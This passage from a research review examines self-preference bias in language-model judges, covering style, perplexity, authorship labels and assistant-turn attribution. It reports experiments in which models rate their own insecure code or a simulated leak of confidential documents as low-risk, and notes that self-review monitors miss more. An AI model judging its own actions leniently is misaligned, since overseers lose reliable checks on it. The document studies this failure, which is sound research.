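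To compare the effects of style and belief, the researchers had the judge and its competitor each write a justification for the other's option. When the judge's own option was wrong, the judge then saw that option with the competitor's reasoning, and the correct option with reasoning it had written itself. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option. The two weaker ones did worse than before and tended to stay with their original option. So the wording of an argument can outweigh a strong judge's earlier opinion, although a judge may also find its own way of arguing more convincing.

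Rewriting had a similar effect on Python code. After an outside model changed the style of programs by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B without changing their output, both Llama models became better at noticing when a competitor's program was correct and their own was not. But recognition does not track the improvement well. Against GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in these cases rose from 23% to 55%, but it recognised its own program 14% of the time both before and after. There were probably only about 22 such cases, judging from the percentages, so this is weak evidence at most, but it fits a preference for certain styles better than a preference based on recognition.

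*Beyond the Surface* also identifies text style and the data used in a judge's later training as factors in self-preference. According to a summary of that work in a later paper by Dmitrij Żatuchin, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

### Preferring whatever is familiar

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* offers an explanation that doesn't require recognition. It uses conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people had voted between two models' answers to the same request. For each judge, the researchers computed the perplexity of both answers, sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity, and compared the judge's choices with the human votes.

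Most of the six open models they tested favoured the answer with the lower perplexity, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that contained one of the judge's own answers from those that did not. If *d* is the difference in perplexity between an answer and its rival, familiarity accounts for all of the self-preference when

P(judge picks answer | d, own) = P(judge picks answer | d, another model's).

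For four of the six models, the two rates were about the same at every level of *d*. Every judge also gave its own answers a lower average perplexity than other models' answers. A judge that picks the more familiar text would therefore pick its own more often, even if it could not recognize its own writing.

The study has a large gap, because the researchers couldn't obtain perplexity values for GPT-4, which had by far the strongest self-preference. They tested the account on models with little or moderate bias instead. They later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, whose judgments also followed perplexity more closely than people's did. But the dataset had no answers by these models, so the researchers couldn't check whether the models favored their own text. Perplexity also correlates with other properties of a text, such as plain wording or a common format, which a judge may like for reasons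 other than perplexity.

The researchers found that GPT-4's individual verdicts often seemed to favour a policy on how to respond. In one case, a user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer included a disclaimer that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, followed by a list, while GPT-3.5's answer was just a list. Human voters and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Its training may have taught it both to write such disclaimers and to value them.

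Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested familiarity and recognition with more recent models, using checklists instead of pairs. Twelve models wrote programs for LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, and then judged whether each program would pass each hidden test. For tests that a program failed when run, the researchers measured how often the judge had marked them as passed. They divided this rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for programs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

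When GPT-5 judged programs on tests they had failed, it passed its own 38% of the time and other models' 1.9% of the time, a ratio of about 20. Part of this gap may arise because a model that misunderstood a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it again when checking. The bugs in strong models' programs were also harder for all judges to find. But when the researchers kept only tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs had failed, GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to pass its own program.

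Pombal and colleagues could compute perplexity for the nine judges with open weights, and they used it to sort all programs into four groups by how familiar they were to the judge. The judges' own programs were nearly all in the most familiar group, where the ratio was 1.48 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the self-preference on code, although the judge's own programs may still have been the most familiar ones within that group. The ratio in the most familiar group was only 1.03 on medical chat answers and 0.94 on IFEval, so little or no preference was left there.

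They also asked the judges whether they had written each text. On programs that a judge correctly recognised as its own, the ratio was 1.88. On its own programs that it failed to recognise, the ratio was 0.72, so the judge was stricter with them than with other models' programs. The difference was smaller on medical answers (1.01 for recognised answers and 0.78 for unrecognised ones), and on IFEval the two values (1.16 and 1.09) had overlapping intervals.

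Pombal and colleagues see this as agreeing with Panickssery and colleagues, and it fits the recognition hypothesis better than any other evidence from untrained models. But the judges decided for themselves which programs to claim as their own. A judge that sees no mistake in a program may both rule that it passes the tests and claim to have written it, while a judge that spots a mistake may do neither. The quality heuristic therefore predicts the same split even if recognition doesn't influence the verdict.

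### A taste shared by all models

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, asked models to choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film. In a small comparison, human choosers preferred the human-written product descriptions to GPT-4's by 138 to 59, but preferred GPT-4's paper abstracts to the human-written ones by 167 to 88.

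Five models served as both writers and choosers in the final design, so its results form a grid for each kind of text, with a row for each writer and a column for each chooser. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the three grids from 21,828 recorded choices to find out whether a model likes its own text more than the other models do. The share of choices *y* that went to writer *i*'s text when model *j* was choosing is

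yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ · [i = j] + eᵢⱼ.

*aᵢ* reflects how appealing writer *i*'s text is to all choosers, and *bⱼ* reflects how strongly chooser *j* leans towards model text in general. The bracket is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference for one's own text. In a complete grid, γ equals the average of the cells where models judge their own text minus the average of all the other cells.

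| Kind of text | Premium for own text (points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Products | +1.3 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | −1.0 | 0.74 |
| Films | +5.4 | 0.07 |
| All three | +1.9 | 0.14 |

The *p* values come from relabelling which chooser counts as which writer's "self". With five models, there are 120 ways to do this. In the combined data, 17 of them gave a premium at least as large as the real one, so *p* = 0.14. The 95% interval for the combined premium runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points. Żatuchin estimates that the design had a 97% chance of detecting a true premium of 5 points but could easily have missed one of 3 points. The shared preference is much larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of cases.

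Choosers also had strong position biases, and Żatuchin checked whether these could hide a preference for their own text. The order of the options determined Llama 3.1 70B's choice for 72% of its own product descriptions but only 26% of other models'. This made the model appear to disfavor its own text by 19.5 points. Excluding the items decided by order, the difference was 1.9 points in its own text's favor. Across the four rows of data where this check was possible, order had about the same influence on models' own texts as on others'.

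The result has a narrow scope. None of the five models is newer than 2024, and each choice was between a model's text and a human's, so no model chose between its own text and another model's. The models also weren't asked to recognise their own text. Żatuchin declares a commercial interest in a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and whether models have the same preferences matters to that business. However, the counts come from the original study's public data, so others can check them. The pattern also matches the résumé experiments, where models favoured their own summaries far more strongly when the alternative was written by a human than when it was written by another model.

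Żatuchin applied the same test to an older grid by Tan and colleagues, which is closer to how an agent uses memory. Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection of documents and one written by a model. A model's own passages had an advantage of 14.8 points, with a *p* value of 0.04, the lowest possible with a grid of four models. But passages by a model of the same family had a similar advantage, of 16.3 points in an analysis that included both effects. When a model writes a passage to answer a question, it includes what it already believes. It may later favour the passage because it wrote it or because it agrees with it, and the grid can't separate these two explanations. The support agent's note has the same problem. If a large invoice led the agent to guess that the customer was on the enterprise plan, the same invoice would probably lead it to the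 same guess again, and it could find the note convincing without recognising it.

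## Text presented as the model's own

Żatuchin's reanalysis could not tell whether a model favours a passage because it wrote it or because it agrees with it. Researchers can avoid this problem by holding one text fixed and changing only what the prompt implies about its author. Suppose a judge gives a summary 5 points under the heading "your summary" and 4 points under "another model's summary". The summary's quality, its familiarity and the judge's agreement with it can't explain the extra point, because they were the same both times. For a text *x* and a score *s*, the attribution effect is

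A(x) = s(x; presented as own) − s(x; presented as another's).

A positive value can mean that the judge marks up the text it takes to be its own, or that it marks down the text it takes to be someone else's. A third score, with no author given, separates the two:

A(x) = [s(x; own) − s(x; no author)] + [s(x; no author) − s(x; another's)].

A prompt can present a text as the model's own by labeling it as the model's work or by putting it in an assistant turn. Both methods test whether a model judges a text more favorably because it takes the text to be its own.

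### Swapped labels on summaries

Panickssery and colleagues labelled pairs of news summaries with their sources. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever one-sentence summary was labelled as their own, even when the labels were swapped. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the longer highlights, or for Llama 2 on either kind of summary. A single sentence may give a model so little to assess that the label decides its preference, but the researchers did not test this. Llama 2's strong position bias left little room for the labels to have an effect.

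Panickssery and colleagues present the reversal as evidence that recognition causes preference. The reversal shows that an authorship label can change a judge's verdict, but not that judges infer authorship when they read unlabelled text.

Another problem with labels that name a model is that models have reputations. In an experiment by Saraf and colleagues, the label "Claude" raised the scores that three commercial models gave, while the label "Gemini" lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini to disparage itself, although both may have been reacting to the names as the other judges did.

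### "Your own" against "another language model"

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed both names and style from the comparison. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same pool of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it thought most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. Since the models wrote nothing, their selections contained none of their own wording. Their choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

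The same ten models then rated all 300 unlabeled selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities: originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the ingredients depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story would have a point). Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average than the others'. Much of this difference was deserved. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every judge rated its selections highly.

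A regression that controlled for each judge's strictness and each selector's quality estimated self-preference at 0.18 points. The estimate fell to zero when the researchers left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given almost every selection one of two adjacent scores. In another analysis, which kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them, the average was no longer statistically significant, but the judges differed so much that some may still have favoured their own selections.

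For the labelled test, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair had one of the judge's own selections and one by another model, and the judge had scored the two about equally without labels. The judge rated each selection separately, sometimes after reading that it was "your own selection" and sometimes after reading that it came from "another language model". Half of the labels were false.

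The "own" label produced scores 0.43 points higher than the "other" label. The gap was 0.57 for dimensionality, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for tellability and 0.29 for coherence. The true source made a difference of only 0.02 points, as expected, because the researchers had matched the selections on the judge's own scores. False labels had about the same effect as true ones. Under the "own" label, judges gave an average of 4.92 to selections they had made and 4.91 to selections they had not.

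The table compares each judge's labelled scores with the scores it had given without labels. The last column is the difference in score between the two labels.

| Judge | "Your own" | "Another language model" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
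| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (not significant) | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with unlabelled selections, six raised their scores for "own" and lowered them for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own", while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "other". Averaged over the ten, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the "other" label took away about 0.28, so roughly two thirds of the gap came from marking down work attributed to other models. This split is less certain than the gap itself because, in the example that Chae and colleagues print, the labelled prompt also mentions what the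 selection was for, and the unlabelled prompt does not.

Chae and colleagues also argue against the familiarity account on the grounds that judges that favor familiar material should have preferred their own selections even without labels. This argument is weak because all the sentences came from one pool and appeared in random order, so a judge's own selections may have been hardly more familiar to it than the rest. The labelled test is better evidence, since the selection was identical under both labels.

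To test whether the effect extends to ordinary prose, the researchers had the ten models write 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no significant effect on expected effectiveness. A judge may therefore find a proposal more exciting and less practical because it believes the proposal is its own. Neither task has right answers, and labels might matter less in tasks where a judge can check the answers.

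### An identity assigned by the prompt

A prompt can also leave the text unlabelled and tell the model its own identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) used a word-association task in which a model sees two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and puts one next to each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. In 87–98% of answers on the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to match their own names with the pleasant words and their rivals' names with the unpleasant ones.

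When Lehr and colleagues used GPT-4o through the programming interface (API), the preference disappeared (51% and 53%). They suspected that the website's hidden instructions tell the model it is ChatGPT, whereas the API leaves this out. They therefore added one line to the system prompt, telling the model either its real identity or that it was the rival. The table shows how often the model's answers favoured its real name.

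| Model and comparison | Told its real identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT against Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, GPT against Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini against GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini against Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

In three of the four comparisons, the preference moved to the assigned name. The exception was Gemini when told that it was ChatGPT. In a parallel task, it still matched words such as "I" and "mine" with the name Gemini 44% of the time, so it had only partly adopted the false identity. The preference also followed the assigned identity when the rival was "Kingo", a model that Lehr and colleagues had invented, so it doesn't depend on what a model learned about the rival in training.

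The assigned identity also affected the models' preferences for related names. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of answers when told that it was ChatGPT and in 10% when told that it was Gemini. Opinions of the companies' chief executives shifted less, probably because the models already had stronger associations with them. The models favoured Google's Sundar Pichai most, whichever identity the researchers assigned.

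Lehr and colleagues call this "self-love" and stress that it implies no sentience. A more modest reading is that the model is playing a part. A system prompt is an instruction, so a model told that it is Gemini may answer as it expects Gemini would. The word-association task also gives the model nothing else to base an answer on.

When the model had other information, the effect was much smaller. Lehr and colleagues asked models to rate a job applicant who had praised one of the models, security software built on one of them, and a hospital chatbot powered by one of them. The option linked to the assigned identity scored significantly higher in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the median difference was only about 0.15 points on scales where most averages were between 4 and 6. The largest difference was about 0.55, when GPT-4o was assigned the identity of Gemini and rated the safety of the hospital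 chatbot.

A name is therefore an unreliable way to mark a text as the model's own. GPT-4o may read "written by GPT-4o" as a statement about another model if the prompt doesn't tell it that it is GPT-4o. Lehr and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash readily said they were Claude 2.0, although the questions were leading, such as "Which version of Claude are you?" A label such as "written by you" avoids this problem.

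### Label effects without self-recognition

A label can affect a model's judgments even if the model does not recognise its own text. The model only has to read the label and treat "you" or an assigned name as referring to itself. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, false labels changed scores as much as true ones, and in the word-association task the models judged no text of their own. Two further experiments show the same thing especially clearly, because they used answers that a model could not have recognised from the wording.

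Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city by answering "a" or "b". In a second message, they gave it advice from a fictional model, whose answer and stated accuracy they could set, and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible in the conversation and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

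The researchers then told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma changed its answer in 33.2% of cases with the first answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, so its tendency to keep the first answer had disappeared. A single letter has no style, and Gemma had given the answer in both versions of the experiment, so the tendency depended on the source given in the prompt. Gemma also wasn't simply copying the earlier letter. On an easy task where the researchers had replaced its answer with a wrong one, it dropped the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer.

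Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found the opposite tendency when models exchange arguments. In their set-up, several copies of one model answer a question, each sees another copy's answer, and each answers again. The prompt usually marks which answer is the model's own and which belongs to a peer. Choi and colleagues looked at cases where the two answers differed and compared how often the model switched to the peer's answer with how often it kept its own:

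Δ = P(switch to peer's answer | disagreement) − P(keep own answer | disagreement).

If each answer counts as evidence with a weight that depends on its label, Δ has a simple form. Let *bₚ* and *bₒ* be the model's prior belief in the peer's answer and in its own, let *wₚ* and *wₒ* be the weights of the labels, and let *N* be the total of all beliefs after the update. Then

Δ = [(bₚ − bₒ) + (wₚ − wₒ)] / N.

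The difference in beliefs averages out to zero here because both answers come from copies of the same model. A Δ far from zero must come from the labels, and removing them should bring it to zero. For Qwen 2.5 32B on MMLU, Δ was 0.608 with the labels and 0.024 without them. Qwen gave its own answer *less* weight when it could see which one was its own. Most combinations of four open models and three benchmarks showed the same deference to peers, although Mistral 7B favoured its own answers on a set of maths word problems. Since every agent was the same model, even one with perfect self-recognition could not have told its own answer from its peer's without the labels.

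The direction of a label effect therefore depends on the task. Models judging story ingredients marked down other models' work, whereas models in debates deferred to it. Kumaran and colleagues saw signs of both tendencies in Gemma. It stuck to its answers when it could see them, but when its answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify. They suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential to others.

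There is little evidence on whether models respond differently to corrections when a draft is labelled as their own. In an early pilot, Guey and Bougault showed GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku the same drafts and the same valid fixes, describing each draft either as "a draft you wrote" or as the work of another AI model. The models accepted 44.3% of the fixes when the draft was labelled as their own and 43.5% when it was labelled as another model's. It tested only 35 fixes to 11 drafts, and about half of the rejections were because the models said a fix duplicated another one, so the pilot could easily have missed a moderate effect.

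### Actions in the model's own turn

Developers often ask an agent to check what it has just done, for example whether a code change is ready to merge. The action then sits in an assistant turn, and no label is needed to present it as the agent's own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared three ways of asking for such a check:

- In the baseline, the action appears in a user turn of a new conversation.
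- In the previous-turn format, the action appears in an assistant turn and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in several settings. In one, models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated their correctness, and the projects' own tests showed which fixes worked. In another, the researchers planted comments in a project's files that steered models towards insecure code. They kept only the cases in which a model had followed the comments, then asked it to rate the security risk or decide whether to approve the change. Two further settings involved agents using a computer. One had 200 prepared situations, such as scam emails and false security warnings, and the other was a simulated office where an agent with access to email could leak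 confidential documents.

Models generally rated an action as safer or more correct when it was presented as their own. On the bug fixes, Khullar and colleagues measured the probability that a working fix gets a higher rating than a failing one. For GPT-5's own fixes, this was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. GPT-5's ratings of failing fixes, which a check is supposed to catch, rose more than its ratings of working ones.

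In one of the insecure-code tests, a model was five times as likely to approve a change that followed the planted comments when the change appeared as its own. In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own act. The opposite shift was five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

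Khullar and colleagues also tested the effect of labels alone. They left the insecure code in a user turn and wrote that the model had produced it, that another model had, or nothing about its origin. Each model's average risk ratings under the three conditions typically stayed within 0.5 points of each other on a ten-point scale. The ratings dropped much further when the model rated code it had generated earlier in the same conversation.

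This is compatible in size with the label effect that Chae and colleagues found, despite the apparent contradiction. Their effect of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 corresponds to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their effect of 0.20 points for research proposals corresponds to about 0.2. The smaller effect would fall within the differences that Khullar and colleagues treat as negligible. Whether code has a security hole is also less a matter of taste than whether story ingredients are original. Both studies found that a bare label has a modest effect, and the results for code suggest that the turn in which the text appears can have a much larger one.

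### Why a model's real output gets the most lenient rating

Placing text in the model's own turn affects its ratings most when the model actually wrote the text. Khullar and colleagues had models rate each other's code and short stories in the same formats, and ratings became milder mainly when a model rated its own output. Claude Sonnet 4 separated GPT-5's working bug fixes from failing ones equally well whether they appeared in a user turn or in its own turn (0.99 in each format).

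Two conditions therefore have to coincide. A model rates its own code soberly when the code arrives in a user turn, and it often rates another model's code soberly even in an assistant turn. If *r* is how favourable a rating is, the quantity of interest is the difference between two differences:

[r(own text, assistant turn) − r(own text, user turn)] − [r(other text, assistant turn) − r(other text, user turn)].

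Suppose a model rates its own failing fix 3 out of 10 in a user turn and 6 in an assistant turn, while it rates another model's failing fix 3 and 3.5. Moving the fix to the assistant turn adds 3 points to the model's own fix and 0.5 to the other model's, so 2.5 points depend on the text being the model's own. A generally lenient judge, or a question that sounds milder as a follow-up, would not produce this difference.

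Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers "in some way". If so, the models probably could not report that recognition, because those that St. Amand and colleagues tested were barely better than chance at saying whether a single text in an assistant turn was theirs. Familiarity is another possible explanation. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, the gap in entropy between a model's own text and other text was largest in the assistant turn, so a model may treat an unsurprising reply in its own turn as not needing further checking.

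The earlier conversation may also matter because it contains whatever led the model to act. For example, a comment that persuaded the model to write insecure code could persuade it again when it reviews that code. An experiment could test this by keeping the code in the model's own turn but removing the material that prompted it. Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism to later work.

The pattern has exceptions. In the prepared computer-use situations, models rated risks lower when the actions appeared in their own turn, although none of them had produced the actions. But seven of the ten models rated essays written by others as more harmful, on average, when the essays appeared as the model's own. Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points harsher, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points milder. Guey and Bougault's main experiment is another exception because models showed no sign of defending their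 own drafts, but those models accepted or rejected a specific edit instead of rating the draft.

A monitor that looks reliable when developers test it on prepared examples can miss more when it reviews its own actions. Copying the action into a new conversation avoids most of this problem, but the computation already done for the original conversation can't be reused.

An agent that resumes a saved transcript word for word meets both conditions, because its old actions are still in its own turns. A reworded note that returns in a tool or user turn meets neither. Khullar and colleagues did not test long sessions or automatically condensed transcripts, so their results don't show how much of the leniency remains when an agent sees only a summary of its past.

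## From rating a text to relying on it

A model's opinion of a text can differ from its reliance on it, meaning how far the text changes what the model does.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how models rate an answer and how they rely on it. They gave twelve models a problem and an answer from an outside source, such as a calculator. In separate trials, each model judged whether the answer was correct and solved the problem with the same answer in the prompt.

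In one type of problem, the model had to set variables to true or false so that a list of logical conditions held. To check a proposed solution, it only had to go through the list. Yet models that had correctly rejected a proposal still gave it as their own answer 93–100% of the time. In the most extreme case, a model rejected every invalid proposal when checking and then adopted every one when solving. On scientific problems, models adopted up to 99.4% of the proposals they had rejected.

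The same split appeared inside the models. Kawada and Kellis could read the verdict from Llama's activations, but pushing the activations in that direction left its answers almost unchanged. A similar push did change Gemma's answers. Some of the gap between verdict and answer may come from the prompt, because a model given a proposal along with a problem may assume it should use the proposal. An agent receives its notes in much the same way, so it may make the same assumption.

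The support agent might therefore call its line a guess when asked and still grant the credit. It might also rate the line more highly because of an authorship label, as the judges in Chae and colleagues' experiments did with story ingredients, without acting on the line more often.

### Planting a false claim

Researchers can measure reliance by planting a false claim in the prompt and counting how often the answer follows it. A true claim would be less useful, since the model might have given the same answer without it. They measure the effect of a label by changing only the label, as in the rating experiments.

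Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, did this with 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. For each question, they picked a wrong option at random and stated it as the answer before the question. The sentence was the same each time, but the word in front of it could be "Reference", "Instruction" or "Example", among others. For a label ℓ, the adoption rate is

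adoption(ℓ) = (questions where the model picks the planted option) / (all questions).

GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer in 95.6% of cases under the label "Instruction", 80.2% under "Reference", 71.6% under "Evidence" and 11.4% under "Example". With no label, the rate was 72.4%.

An adoption rate overstates reliance, because a model would sometimes pick the planted option anyway. Without any planted claim, GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly, so it picked the planted option in at most 14.6% of them. Subtracting this from its 72.4% adoption rate for the unlabelled claim gives a reliance of at least 57.8 percentage points. The baseline cancels out in a comparison of two labels on the same questions.

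All four models that Zhu and colleagues tested adopted the claim least often when it was labelled "Example", with rates 56–84 percentage points below those for each model's most effective label. Llama 3 8B adopted it most often (88.4%) when the label was the invented word "Zorple", compared with 73.4% with no label. Even a meaningless label can thus increase reliance, so an experiment on "your own note" should compare it with other labels as well as with no label.

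Labels mattered less when the model could work out the answer. On arithmetic word problems, GPT-5.5 never adopted a false answer presented as a previous solution. The support agent's situation is closer to the multiple-choice test, because the agent can't derive a customer's plan by reasoning and the line contains an answer it can use directly.

### Generated against retrieved passages

An earlier experiment on reliance, whose grid Żatuchin later reanalysed, compared different texts instead of different labels. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models two passages for each question, one retrieved from Wikipedia by a search system and one written by a language model.

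The researchers kept only questions where exactly one of the passages, shown alone, led the model to the right answer. They matched the average length of the passages and randomised their order. Given both passages, the models answered 71–95% of the questions correctly when only the generated passage had led to the right answer, but 15–22% when only the retrieved passage had.

The models also favoured passages by other models. The preference was usually strongest for their own, but Llama 2 7B relied most on passages by the larger Llama 2 13B. Overall, the models had a general preference for generated passages and a smaller extra preference for their own.

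Tan and colleagues tested several explanations, including whether the models were just choosing the passage that agreed with the answer they would have given anyway. They asked each question without any passages and kept only the cases where the model's answer differed from both passages' answers. In these cases, GPT-3.5 still followed its own passage 67.8% of the time, the retrieved passage 12.9% of the time, and its original answer only 0.9% of the time.

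Two properties of the passages explained part of the preference. Generated passages resembled the question more closely, and the models' preference for them was generally stronger where this difference was larger. Generated passages were also complete, whereas the search system cut articles into pieces of about 100 words. The researchers tested the effect of completeness with the score

D = (G − R) / (G + R),

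where *G* is the share of answers that follow the generated passage and *R* the share that follow the retrieved one. A score of 1 means that the model always follows the generated passage, and 0 means that it follows both equally often. On questions from the Natural Questions set where only the retrieved passage was right, cutting off the generated passages in the same way lowered *D* from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama 2 13B.

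All of these models date from 2023. The 2026 experiments on source labels use a different design, so they don't show whether current models still favour generated passages. Kawada and Kellis do provide newer evidence on agreement, which Tan and colleagues had largely ruled out as an explanation. Excluding cases where a passage matches the model's first answer still leaves cases where it matches an answer the model gives a fairly high probability.

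Kawada and Kellis describe how a proposed answer *v* changes a model's odds between *v* and another answer *y*:

log [p(v)/p(y)] = w · log [q(v)/q(y)] + φ.

Here *q* is the model's probabilities before it sees the proposal, and *p* is its probabilities afterwards. The weight *w* determines how much *q* contributes to *p*, and φ is the proposal's influence. A model that followed Bayes' rule would have *w* = 1. On an arithmetic task, all nine models measured had *w* between 0.20 and 0.65.

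Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, one of its common mistakes 0.1 and one of its rare mistakes 0.001. With *w* = 0.5 and φ = 2, a message proposing the common mistake makes it about 2.6 times as likely as the right answer, while a message proposing the rare mistake makes it about a quarter as likely as the right answer. Kawada and Kellis confirmed this pattern in experiments, where models adopted errors typical of themselves more readily than errors typical of other sources.

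A model's false notes will often contain its typical errors, so it could rely on them more than on other false notes.

### "Your own earlier finding"

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) provides the closest test of an "own" label. It studied two medical models that answer questions about radiology images, LLaVA-Med (built on Mistral 7B) and MedGemma (4 billion parameters). Each model first answered a question and gave a short justification. GPT-4o mini then changed one clinical detail in the justification, such as the side of the body or whether an abnormality was present, so that the text implied a different answer.

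The researchers showed the edited text to the model again with the image and the question, changing only the label in front of the text. The table gives the share of cases in which the model switched to the answer that the false text implied. The last row comes from a separate test, where the text had no label and appeared as the model's own reasoning just before its answer.

| How the false finding appeared | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
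|---|---|---|
| "Your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |
| "Evidence" | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note" | 24.0% | 42.5% |
| Placed in the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |

Neither model relied on text labeled "own" more than on text with the neutral label. In LLaVA-Med, the "own" label lowered adoption from 34.3% to 16.0%. But attributing the text to a radiologist or a student also lowered adoption by about 10 points, so only about 8 points of the drop are specific to the "own" label. MedGemma responded to the "own" label as it did to the neutral one. The only clear effect of source was that it relied on the student slightly less than on the senior radiologist.

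Rewording a justification without altering its facts changed only 1.7% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 2.8% of MedGemma's.

Bhowal and Mahanta suggest, but did not test, that LLaVA-Med may have learned in training to treat users' claims as authoritative and its own as open to revision. The result would fit the debates that Choi and colleagues studied, where models gave less weight to an answer when they could see it was their own. But it comes from one phrase and one small model, and MedGemma shows that it doesn't hold for medical models in general.

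The models may also have relied less on the finding because they could check it against the image. In a related test, replacing the image with a grey rectangle made the models change their answers more often, by 2.4 points for LLaVA-Med and 12.4 points for MedGemma. A model reading a note about a customer's plan usually has nothing similar to check it against.

LLaVA-Med adopted the false finding 4.6 times as often when it appeared in the model's reasoning as when the prompt attributed it to the model. The model can reject the prompt's claim about who wrote the finding, but it simply continues from text in its reasoning. The gap may not be due to position alone, however, because the two tests used different prompts and the reasoning test made the model answer immediately after the false finding.

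### Tool results and the assistant's earlier statements

A memory entry often returns as a tool result, so how much a model relies on it could depend on how the model treats tools. Kawada and Kellis found that models gave their earlier opinion a larger weight *w* when a user stated a number than when a tool returned the same number. In the invented example, lowering *w* from 0.5 to 0.3 would make the model's rare mistake as likely as the right answer. A smaller weight does not by itself show that models follow tools more often than users, because the push φ can also depend on the source.

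*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 with a simpler task. The model had to give the colour code of an invented item or abstain, and the only evidence was a false code Bronder had planted in the conversation. In the first two studies, the code appeared in a tool result or in an earlier assistant statement. In the third, the user announced two records in advance, and the code appeared in a tool result or in plain text after it.

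| Study | No claim | Earlier assistant statement | Tool result | Announced plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 24 | 0 of 22 | 14 of 24 | not tested |
| Second | not tested | 0 of 24 | 7 of 24 | not tested |
| Third | not tested | not tested | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

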